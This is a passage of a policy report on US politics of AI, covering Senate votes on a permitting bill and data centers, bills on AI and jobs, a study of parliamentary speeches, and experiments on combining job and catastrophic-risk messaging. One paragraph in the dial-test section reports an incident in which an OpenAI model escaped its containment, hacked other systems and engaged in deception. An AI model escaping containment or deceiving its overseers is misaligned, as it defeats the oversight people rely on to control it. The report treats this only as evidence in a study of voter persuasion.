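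Five Democrats voted to take up the bill on November 10 but against passing it: Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Andy Kim of New Jersey, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. They may have wanted a debate but disliked the final text, especially since the Senate adopted no amendments from rank-and-file members. All 21 senators who voted no on November 10 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2026) also voted no on passage.

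### Why a no vote was not a vote for data centers

Some of the bill's strongest opponents wanted tougher limits on data centers. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, the Democratic senators from Oregon, held up the final vote while they sought amendments, including one to ban data centers on public lands. Both voted no, as did Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a national moratorium on new data centers with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

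Outside Congress, opponents of BAAJA ran a campaign named No Dirty Data Center Deal, and an organizer at the environmental group Oil Change International called the bill "a massive giveaway to the data center industry". Supporters, including Heinrich, said it would make the industry pay its fair share.

Other opponents had reasons unrelated to data centers. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, supported permitting reform but objected to changes to historic preservation law that she said would undermine tribal sovereignty. Merkley argued that building more renewable energy would not slow climate change if the bill also promoted fossil fuels. The election had just given Democrats a stronger position in the next Congress, and he and several others wanted to wait and write a better bill then.

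A yes vote is just as ambiguous, because a senator might have wanted cheaper power for households, new power lines for wind farms, new gas pipelines, or more data centers. Labor unions also praised the act, so some senators may have been thinking of construction jobs. Scoring a yes as support for or opposition to data centers would mislabel many senators, as it would for the budget bill that contained the AI moratorium.

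### Senators from the same state

Comparing two senators from the same state avoids some of these problems. Both represent the same electricity customers, data centers and construction workers, so the state's overall exposure can't by itself explain why one voted yes and the other no. Eleven same-state pairs of senators from the same party split in the November 19 vote on passage, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026).

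| State | Voted yes | Voted no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | Mark Warner (D) | Tim Kaine (D) |
| Arizona | Ruben Gallego (D) | Mark Kelly (D) |
| Colorado | John Hickenlooper (D) | Michael Bennet (D) |
| Delaware | Chris Coons (D) | Lisa Blunt Rochester (D) |
| Hawaii | Brian Schatz (D) | Mazie Hirono (D) |
| Minnesota | Amy Klobuchar (D) | Tina Smith (D) |
| Nevada | Jacky Rosen (D) | Catherine Cortez Masto (D) |
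| New Mexico | Martin Heinrich (D) | Ben Ray Luján (D) |
| New York | Chuck Schumer (D) | Kirsten Gillibrand (D) |
| Missouri | Eric Schmitt (R) | Josh Hawley (R) |
| South Dakota | John Thune (R) | Mike Rounds (R) |

Virginia's senators are the most important pair because of the size of the state's data-center industry. Kaine had also voted on November 10 against taking up the bill, when Warner did not vote. Kaine may have been thinking of a different local interest. In 2023 he tried to remove from a debt-limit bill a provision forcing approval of the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which crosses southwestern Virginia. BAAJA makes it easier to build pipelines and harder to sue over them, so the pipeline's neighbors and Dominion's customers might have wanted different votes from him. This explanation is a guess based on his record.

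In 21 states, both senators belonged to the Democratic caucus and both voted on passage. Thirteen of those 42 senators voted yes. Nine of the 21 pairs split, about as many as would be expected if the yes votes had fallen at random among the 42 senators. Democrats from the same state were no more likely to agree than Democrats from different states. With so few pairs, this comparison could easily miss a modest state effect, but a strong one should have made splits rarer.

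The votes of same-state senators who agreed don't suggest a strong effect either. Both senators voted no in Georgia, where companies are building many data centers, and in Vermont, which has hardly any. Hawaii's senators split, as Virginia's did, although Hawaii has no data center industry comparable to Virginia's.

Senators' roles in Washington explain some of the splits. Heinrich negotiated the bill. Dunham (2026) points out in *The BAAJA Democrats* that Schumer, Klobuchar, Warner and Schatz all belonged to the Senate leadership and voted yes. These roles account for the yes vote in five of the nine Democratic pairs. But Dick Durbin of Illinois, the second-ranking Senate Democrat, voted no.

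Party predicted senators' votes much better than state or role did. Of the senators who voted, 47 of 49 Republicans supported the bill, compared with 15 of 46 members of the Democratic caucus.

### Democrats in the House

House districts are smaller than most states, so House votes should reveal more about local interests. Dunham reports that seven of the nine House Democrats from districts Trump won in 2024 voted for BAAJA, while Democrats in safe seats mostly voted no. This fits the finding on trade that members adapt most where they could lose their seats. But those districts also have more conservative voters, who may favor pipelines regardless of the effect on their electricity bills.

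Ideology and age also divided House Democrats. Nine of the 11 members of the moderate Blue Dog group voted yes, but only 7 of 97 in the Progressive Caucus did. Twenty-eight percent of Democrats under 65 voted yes, compared with 9 percent of those 65 and older. Age has little to do with where data centers are, unless younger members represent different kinds of places. A test of local exposure would have to compare members of similar age and ideology whose constituents face different power costs.

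### Local ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states proposing various restrictions on construction, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

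These results are strong evidence of what voters wanted in those places, but the places were not a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot because somebody proposed a data center and residents organized against it. Towns that welcomed a data center, or never received a proposal, had little reason to vote on one. The results therefore can't show how much a nearby project changes people's opinions.

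National polling suggests that opposition goes well beyond the towns that voted. The Associated Press reports that about six in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, support limiting the number of new data centers. This opposition may explain why both parties wanted credit for making data centers pay and argued mainly over how. Such national pressure can't be detected by comparing states.

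### Restrictions in state legislatures

In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers, blocking facilities of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Maine had few large data centers, so most legislators could support a pause without endangering a project in their districts.

Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, accepted the case for a pause but vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a data center planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The House failed to override the veto. Jay had lost its largest employer when the mill closed and badly needed the jobs and tax revenue the project offered. An analysis of legislators' votes alone would miss how much the project mattered, because it influenced the governor.

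A planned data center project in Virginia seems to have influenced who sponsored a bill. In 2025 the General Assembly passed a bill requiring developers of the largest data centers to study how noise would affect nearby homes and schools before a local government approved the site. Its sponsor, Delegate Josh Thomas, represented part of Prince William County, where developers planned a very large and bitterly contested group of data centers called the Digital Gateway. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill. Thomas's sponsorship fits well with the idea that local exposure shapes what legislators do, but it is a single case, and the bill also needed votes from members without such a project nearby.

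No published study appears to link the location of data centers to votes in a legislature. Since companies may build where officials are already friendly, researchers would do best to compare neighboring districts served by different utilities. Residents of both might live equally far from the same data centers, but only one utility's customers would pay for the new power lines. If their legislators voted differently on who should pay, after accounting for party, electricity bills would be a more likely cause than noise, jobs or the view.

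## Bills and speeches about AI and jobs

Neither chamber of Congress appears to have held a recorded vote on any bill mainly about AI's effects on jobs, although the Senate voted seven times on BAAJA in November 2026. The evidence is therefore limited to the bills legislators sponsor and the speeches they give, and they risk little by doing either. This evidence is also only descriptive, so it can't establish that a legislator's local economy led them to their position.

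### Six bills on data and training

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief from the research organization GovAI, identifies six bills from the year to March 15, 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on work. The bills' two main priorities are gathering better data and supporting training.

| Bill | Gathering data | Helping workers adapt |
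| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly reports from employers on AI's effects on their staff | – |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Research hub, forecasts and disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | – |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Two reports to Congress on training, unemployment insurance and taxes | – |
| Workforce of the Future Act | Study of AI's effects on workers | Education and training grants |
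| AI Workforce Training Act | – | Tax credit for employers that train staff |
| Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act | – | Support for training |

Two of the bills, both summarized in the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, would make employers disclose layoffs caused by AI, but one covers more than layoffs. The Clarity Act would require public companies, federal agencies and some private firms to report layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining related to AI. The PREPARE Act would require employers announcing a mass layoff to say whether AI was a substantial factor. An accounting firm that stops hiring graduates because of software would have something to report under the Clarity Act but not under the PREPARE Act.

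AI may reduce hiring before it causes layoffs. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus think tank told a Senate subcommittee in July that the data on young workers in exposed fields were more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs. Some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

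Employers may also misreport why they cut jobs. A company with falling sales might prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, while one that is replacing people with AI might want to avoid the publicity. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Even imperfect reports could have political effects. A quarterly report naming a local employer might make job losses from AI as visible as factory closures, and it would be much more useful than a national total to a challenger trying to unseat a local member.

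The sums in these bills are small. The PREPARE Act authorizes $53.5 million between 2026 and 2030. The Workforce of the Future Act would provide $90 million in Labor Department grants for workers in the most affected professions, in addition to education grants, according to FedScoop, a government technology news site. The AI Workforce Training Act would refund 30 percent of an employer's training costs, with a maximum refund of $2,500 per employee a year. GovAI doubts that such programs could expand quickly enough if AI disrupted work faster or more severely than earlier technologies did.

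The commission would send Congress two reports over 13 months, according to MeriTalk, a government technology outlet. Members of both parties can support the commission without yet deciding who should pay to help displaced workers.

In the spring of 2026, labor groups including the Economic Policy Institute (2026) and the AFL-CIO's technology institute asked Congress to address discrimination, privacy and workers' rights when employers use AI. A law on those matters would limit employers, whereas the six bills would mostly measure AI's effects or help workers adjust to them.

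### Later proposals for taxes and benefits

Starting in June 2026, several legislators proposed taking money from AI companies and giving it to workers or the public. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a one-time tax on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The companies would pay the tax in shares, which would give the government half of each company, and a fund would pay dividends to taxpayers.

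Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, followed in September with the Make AI Work for Americans Act. It would tax digital advertising, the use of AI, and AI firms' "excess profits", according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The money would go into a fund to pay for training, small-business programs and jobs that depend on human judgment or physical presence. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. Unemployment benefits would replace at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks. The Teamsters' president and the head of the American Federation of Teachers praised the bill in Kelly's collection of endorsements, *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

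On October 23, Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The bill would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. Workers could receive 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). People displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained, and a separate allowance would cover gig workers and others outside the regular system.

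Most of Wyden's bill would help people who lost their jobs for any reason, which avoids having to prove that AI was responsible. Chaudoin and Mangini made a similar case for a better safety net. The bill also expands an unemployment insurance reform that Wyden had proposed earlier, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), so AI gave him a new argument for a policy he already wanted. Treating his statements as a reaction to AI exposure in Oregon would probably exaggerate the state's influence on him.

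Wyden also drafted an excise tax on data center operators to help fund aid to workers. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed taxing certain AI models to pay for grants that create full-time jobs with health coverage and paid leave, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

Republicans and Democrats have jointly sponsored bills to study AI's effects on work, but the largest tax and benefit proposals come from the left. Hawley, a Republican, and Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Clarity Act together. The PREPARE Act has Republican sponsors from Indiana, Ohio and Kansas and Democratic sponsors from Colorado and New Hampshire. Sanders and Kelly had no co-sponsors for their proposals in late September, and Wyden's three co-sponsors were all Democrats. Members of both parties may agree that Congress needs to know more about AI and jobs because agreeing to this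 commits them to little.

### How far the bills have gone

The PREPARE Act had a hearing on July 29 in a Senate subcommittee chaired by its sponsor, Jim Banks. The Clarity Act was still in its earliest stages in mid-2026, according to Built In, a technology news site. Wyden released his bill as a draft, and it would have to pass a Republican-controlled committee. The House draft of the Great American AI Act, which also contains provisions on layoffs, had not become law either.

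Any of these bills that hasn't passed will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Based on the trade precedent, local exposure should affect votes on a bill like the Clarity Act, but nobody can check this without a roll call.

### Five sponsors and their home economies

The table compares five sponsors with the places they represent. The exposure entries for Arizona, California and the Washington area draw on the Brookings map of AI exposure. Those for Missouri, Indiana and Obernolte's district are guesses based on the kinds of work people do there.

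| Sponsor | Place and main industries | AI exposure | Main proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Josh Hawley (R) | Missouri: aircraft, cars, farming, finance, health care | Probably near average | Mandatory reports on AI and jobs |
| Mark Warner (D) | Virginia: federal government, defense contractors, technology, data centers | High around Washington | Mandatory reports and a commission |
| Jim Banks (R) | Indiana: cars, steel, medicines and other manufacturing | Probably below average | Better federal data and forecasts |
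| Mark Kelly (D) | Arizona: computer chips, aerospace, finance, customer service | Among the 15 highest states | Taxes on technology firms to fund workers |
| Jay Obernolte (R) | Inland Southern California: warehouses, military bases, hospitals | Probably well below the state's high figure | House version of the commission bill |

Exposure is a poor predictor of what these five proposed. Kelly and Warner are both Democrats from states with many exposed workers, but Kelly wants new taxes and larger benefits, while Warner has focused on reports and a commission. Hawley wants to compel companies to report, although Missouri probably has less exposure than Warner's Virginia. Banks represents one of the country's most factory-dependent states, where industrial robots have been a bigger issue than software that generates text.

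Their positions and careers could also explain their interest. Banks chairs the subcommittee that deals with employment. Kelly may run for president in 2028 and so has reason to seek a national audience. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers debate AI’s impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow*. His interest in the subject probably comes from that background rather than from the warehouses in his district.

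The sponsors also differ in how much they talk about their home states. In a September speech quoted in O'Sullivan's *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* (2026), Kelly said of the fear of automation, "I hear it from Arizonans every day." He also raised catastrophic risk. In his statement on the Clarity Act, quoted by the business news site ESG Dive, Hawley refers to "the American people" and cites a forecast of rising unemployment, but names no Missouri employer. Warner also argued in national terms when he introduced the commission bill, saying that AI would transform "nearly every sector of our economy" (Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026)).

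Banks made the local connection through witnesses. Two of the experts at his hearing came from Indiana, one from a business research center and one from EmployIndy, a workforce group. The EmployIndy witness, Ken Clark, was more worried about workers losing the early jobs where they gain experience than about mass unemployment. Roll Call reports that the panel largely played down mass unemployment, which fits Banks's emphasis on skills and data. But a subcommittee chair has a lot of influence over who testifies, so the witnesses may reflect his views as much as Indiana's.

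Obernolte told Fox Business that AI would displace workers, who would need new skills and a safety net, but rejected the idea that it would leave fewer jobs overall. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who represents highly exposed Massachusetts and co-sponsored Wyden's bill, warned of people who "go out one day for lunch and come back" to find their jobs gone. Either local exposure or party could explain this contrast.

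These examples are only illustrations, because legislators choose whether to sponsor a bill. Suppose 10 of the 30 senators from the 15 most exposed states sponsor a bill on AI and jobs, as do 10 of the other 70. Senators from the most exposed states would be more than twice as likely to sponsor a bill, at 33 percent compared with 14 percent. Looking only at sponsors could obscure this pattern, because half of them would come from less exposed states. Finding it requires data on the members who sponsored nothing. Researchers could compare all the co-sponsors with members of the same party who stayed off the bills.

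### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg studied 1,514,950 speeches from 33 parliaments rather than selecting a few prominent politicians. They included only lower houses and single-chamber parliaments, so the American speeches come from the House and exclude anything Hawley, Warner, Banks, Kelly or Wyden said in the Senate.

The researchers first searched for words related to AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 speeches. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to identify 5,317 that connected the technology to work, 3,076 of them directly. Gemini also recorded whether the speaker presented AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and up to two responses the speaker proposed. The researchers did not give Gemini the speaker's party, though a speech can easily reveal it.

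To check the results, a human coder labeled 538 speeches and agreed with Gemini 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. For the finer labels, the researchers used an F1 score, which is 1 when the model makes no errors and falls when it misses a label or adds a wrong one. The scores were 0.89 for threats and opportunities and 0.88 for responses. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen to be difficult. On these, agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 percent and the F1 score for responses fell to 0.83.

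These results are good enough to support broad comparisons. They are weaker evidence of accuracy on rare responses, because the scores pool all the labels and so mostly reflect the common ones. For example, Gemini could miss many calls for unemployment benefits without lowering the overall score much.

The share of speeches on AI that concerned work rose from 18.0 percent in 2023 to 33.8 percent in the first four months of 2026, while speeches on AI rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent of all speeches. Speeches about AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.19 percent to 0.57 percent, which is still only about one speech in 175.

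### Few calls for compensation

Speakers mostly wanted to help companies and governments adopt AI. The table gives each response's share of all the responses Gemini recorded.

| Response | Examples | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Safeguards, a say for workers, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
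| Training | New skills for workers, AI education | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

The low figure for compensation is surprising, because much of the research on automation predicts that people who might lose work will demand redistribution. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have created a large enough group of identifiable losers. The six American bills that GovAI found give this explanation some support, since they contained little direct compensation. But Kelly and Wyden released their proposals after the speech data end, so the balance may have changed in the United States. Gathering data, one of Congress's main responses, also does not clearly fit any of the four categories.

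Lost jobs and income made up 53.1 percent of the threats that speakers described. Their proposals for regulation most often concerned copyright and protection for creative work and the media, at 36.1 percent, ahead of safeguards against displacement at 27.2 percent. Rules on algorithms that manage workers, and related safeguards, came last at 13.0 percent. Tennessee's musicians were therefore not unusual in getting legislators' attention. Organized creative industries may be better than office workers at turning a threat to their income into a specific demand. These percentages come from an exploratory computer grouping of speech summaries, so they are less certain than the main categories.

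### Party families and governments

Party families differed little in how often they discussed AI and work, but a lot in what they said about it.

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radical left | Overwhelmingly a threat | Regulation and restriction |
| Green | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement, with substantial regulation |
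| Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic | Mostly an opportunity | Enablement |
| Radical right | Mostly an opportunity | Enablement |

Support for compensation was rare in every party family and came almost entirely from the left. Support for training was similar across party families, perhaps because it appeals both to politicians who want faster adoption and to those who fear job losses. That may also explain why training and data were so prominent in Congress's early bills.

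Although radical-right parties draw support from workers at risk from automation, they described AI as a threat only slightly more often than mainstream conservatives did. Chueri and Törnberg attribute this to political language about national strength and the danger of falling behind, which accommodates AI easily but workplace regulation less well.

Some workers who fear automation may therefore vote for parties that don't express that fear in parliament. Chueri and Törnberg don't go so far as to call this a failure of representation, because the voter surveys cover different countries and years from the speeches. The radical right might still change its message if layoffs become visible, perhaps by blaming foreign technology companies.

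Governing parties were more positive about AI than opposition parties and somewhat more likely to support its adoption, while opposition parties were more likely to favor regulation. This doesn't prove that taking office changes a party's position. A better test would compare a party's positions before and after it entered government, which Britain's Labour Party did in 2024.

The study measures parties and not constituency exposure, so its party averages would not show disagreement within a radical-right party that favors AI overall but whose members from factory towns object. Researchers could look for such members by matching speeches to local AI exposure and comparing members of the same party. This could be done in countries such as Britain, Canada and India, where each member of the lower house represents one district. It would not work for the Dutch parliament, because its members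 are elected nationally and have no district economy to match.

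## Experiments on joining job fears to catastrophic risk

Most voters already agree with legislators who want laws against catastrophic AI risk. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 84 percent of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should act on it. Democrats (87 percent) and Republicans (82 percent) barely differed.

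But few voters treat AI as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken at about the same time. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. The title's "don't care" overstates the result, since people can fear extinction and still put rent and health care first.

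Bundling means joining catastrophic risk and labor concerns in one message, bill or coalition. It might help if worry about jobs adds urgency that warnings about catastrophic risk lack, and it might backfire if people who accept one half of the message dislike the other. No published experiment appears to have compared a combined message with each of its parts, but randomized experiments on closely related questions provide causal evidence on some of the assumptions behind bundling.

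### Jobs against extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

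The study used a best-worst method. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. With 60 message displays per person, a typical participant saw each message three or four times.

The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract the number of times people chose a message as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times it was shown. A message shown 3,500 times and chosen as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score 700 ÷ 3,500, or 0.2. Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero, and a message can score well only if others score poorly.

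On average, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. According to the abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the paper's results it was last or second-last for most groups, and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Using AI to build such weapons is also a catastrophic risk, so the test is stronger evidence against talking about extinction than against warning of catastrophe in general. A Republican legislator might do better warning about bioweapons than about runaway AI.

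The test compared separate messages, none of which was designed to link job fears to the risk of extinction. Its ranking of themes is useful for deciding what to mention first, but it can't measure the effect of a combined message. The lowest-ranked theme may still persuade more people than no message would, and adding it to a message about jobs could make that message stronger, weaker or no different.

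Choosing a message in a survey also takes much less effort than acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This fits the experiment UC Merced described, in which forecasts of AI replacing workers did not change people's policy preferences.

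The researchers have a stake in the subject. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to engage the public on AI risk. Their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The researchers say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want existential risk to come last. But their paper recommends a campaign strategy, which gave them a reason to want some other theme to work.

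In that strategy, public anger about everyday harms leads to safety testing, outside audits and liability rules, which also protect against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues call this plausible but "not automatic", since legislators might pass only age limits for chatbots. Their message test cannot show whether this step would happen, because it depends on what legislators write into bills.

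Messages about jobs may also help one party more than they help any AI policy. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos. Videos offering economic populism about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One script promised anyone replaced by AI a guaranteed new job, paid for by corporations and billionaires. The experiments did not measure support for AI laws. If such a script works by turning people against Republicans, it could make an AI safety bill harder to pass when the bill needs Republican votes in Congress.

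### From present harms to catastrophe

The research firm Engagious came closer to testing a combined message in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they hear.

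The script began with present harms, including lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then moved to catastrophic risks and ended with six policies. Starting with problems people already recognized was meant to build credibility for warnings about dangers they might otherwise dismiss.

In July, starting with jobs and children was not enough to make catastrophe believable to conservatives. The script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

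In August, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

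The incident may well have made the difference, but the focus groups can't establish that. Nobody randomly assigned participants to the scripts, which also differed in other ways. The August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. The August participants may also have been easier to persuade. The report doesn't give the number of participants or the dial scores, so readers can't judge how large or reliable the change was.

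Every group that heard about the incident had first heard about present harms. The incident might have persuaded conservatives just as well on its own. If so, mentioning jobs added nothing to the argument about catastrophe.

The July groups gave another reason to doubt bundling. Participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies were federal testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centers. If people already want a kill switch because they distrust AI companies, a legislator may not need to convince them that AI could kill everyone.

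People may support these policies for different reasons. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, a concern that could lead someone to favor export controls without expecting an AI catastrophe. All participants had also heard about present harms before they considered the policies. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules.

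In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57 percent of voters preferred banning a local data center to allowing one with no AI-specific rules. Only 38 percent preferred the ban when the data center's AI systems would have to meet a set of safeguards. These included protection against extreme risks, job protections such as retraining, security standards and transparency rules. The poll presented the safeguards together, so it's unclear whether jobs, extreme risks or something else caused the 19-point drop.

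### Whether extinction crowds out jobs

Critics argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes. If they are right, adding catastrophic risk to a message about job losses could weaken concern about jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three experiments, mostly in the United States and partly in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

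The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no clear change in the third, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (adjusted *p* = 0.051), and the larger third experiment found no such drop. With 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, a few results this close to significance are unsurprising.

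This experiment is good causal evidence that a warning about extinction does not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which removes one objection to combining the two warnings. It doesn't show that combining them helps, because each group read only one kind of headline. It also averaged concern about lost jobs with concern about bias and misinformation, which could have hidden a change in worry about jobs alone.

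Legislatures might get distracted even when voters don't. A committee that spends its only AI hearing of the year on bioweapons has no time left for call center jobs, even if its members' constituents worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

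### Emails to state legislators

Most of these studies asked members of the public, not legislators. In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment on legislators, working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices and randomly varying the message. Jacobson and colleagues later followed up this experiment with their small survey.

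Some emails contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others included expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest contained only a description of the think tank. The emails also framed AI differently, some as a matter of economic and international competition and others as a matter of ethics. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered for a webinar, or attended one.

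*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the paper on the experiment, reports that stories increased engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent compared with the basic email. These are relative increases, so for every 100 offices that responded to the basic email, about 134 would have responded to a story. The difference between stories and expert information was too small to show that either worked better. Schiff and Schiff found the economic and ethical frames equally effective within each party.

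The result suggests that advocates can get legislators to look at AI without presenting it as an economic issue. That is mildly encouraging for people who want to talk about safety. But the experiment did not test catastrophic risk, its economic frame was about competition with other countries instead of layoffs, and no email combined the two frames. A click is also a much smaller commitment than a vote, and staff may have done much of the clicking.

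Offices engaged more with the emails in states with no AI laws and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. By 2026 most states had passed AI laws and legislators had heard many arguments about AI, so the same emails would probably attract less interest. To pass a law, supporters need more than a legislator's attention. They also have to choose a committee and a policy area for the bill, as supporters of the first state AI bills did through subsystem shopping.

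### The climate precedent

Climate policy has a longer history of bundling. Like AI catastrophe, climate change can seem remote to voters with bills to pay, so supporters of the Green New Deal added jobs and benefits to their climate plans.

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, tested the approach on 2,476 Americans using conjoint experiments, in which people judge packages whose contents vary at random. Comparing responses to many packages let them estimate how much each of 40 policies added to support for the whole package.

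Economic measures such as a job guarantee, unionized clean-energy jobs and retraining for fossil-fuel workers raised support by an average of 12 percentage points, according to the researchers' summary, quoted by Common Dreams (2020). Democrats liked these measures more than Republicans did, but the measures did not lower Republican support. Some social policies, namely free college and government-run health insurance for everyone, made the packages more popular overall but less popular among Republicans.

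A later experiment casts doubt on these gains. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, randomly assigned 2,521 Americans to five groups. One group rated four climate policies alone, and each of the others rated the same policies joined to an extra one. The scale ran from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

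| Added to the climate policies | Change in average support (standard error) | Who changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 (0.02) | No clear change in any group |
| Roads, bridges and rail | −0.01 (0.02) | No clear change in any group |
| Social justice measures | −0.05 (0.02) | Conservatives became less supportive |
| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 (0.02) | Liberals became less supportive |

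None of the added measures raised support. The social justice measures were meant to attract liberals and the regulatory pause was meant to attract conservatives, but neither did. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven, one of the researchers, explains in UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations* that people oppose policies they dislike more strongly than they support policies they like.

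The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The redistribution group in Marshall and colleagues' study saw any of four measures, only one of which concerned jobs, a plan for unionized clean-energy work. The others were higher taxes on households making over $400,000, monthly cash payments and a public health insurance option. Averaging the results across these measures could have hidden a gain from the jobs plan. UC Santa Barbara also reports that the newer study found a pattern similar to that of the 2020 study, in which Democrats became more supportive and Republicans stayed the same, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

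The studies suggest that adding help for workers to a climate proposal does little harm and may do some good, while adding something one side strongly dislikes is risky. If the same holds for AI, retraining would be a safer addition than a large tax on AI companies.

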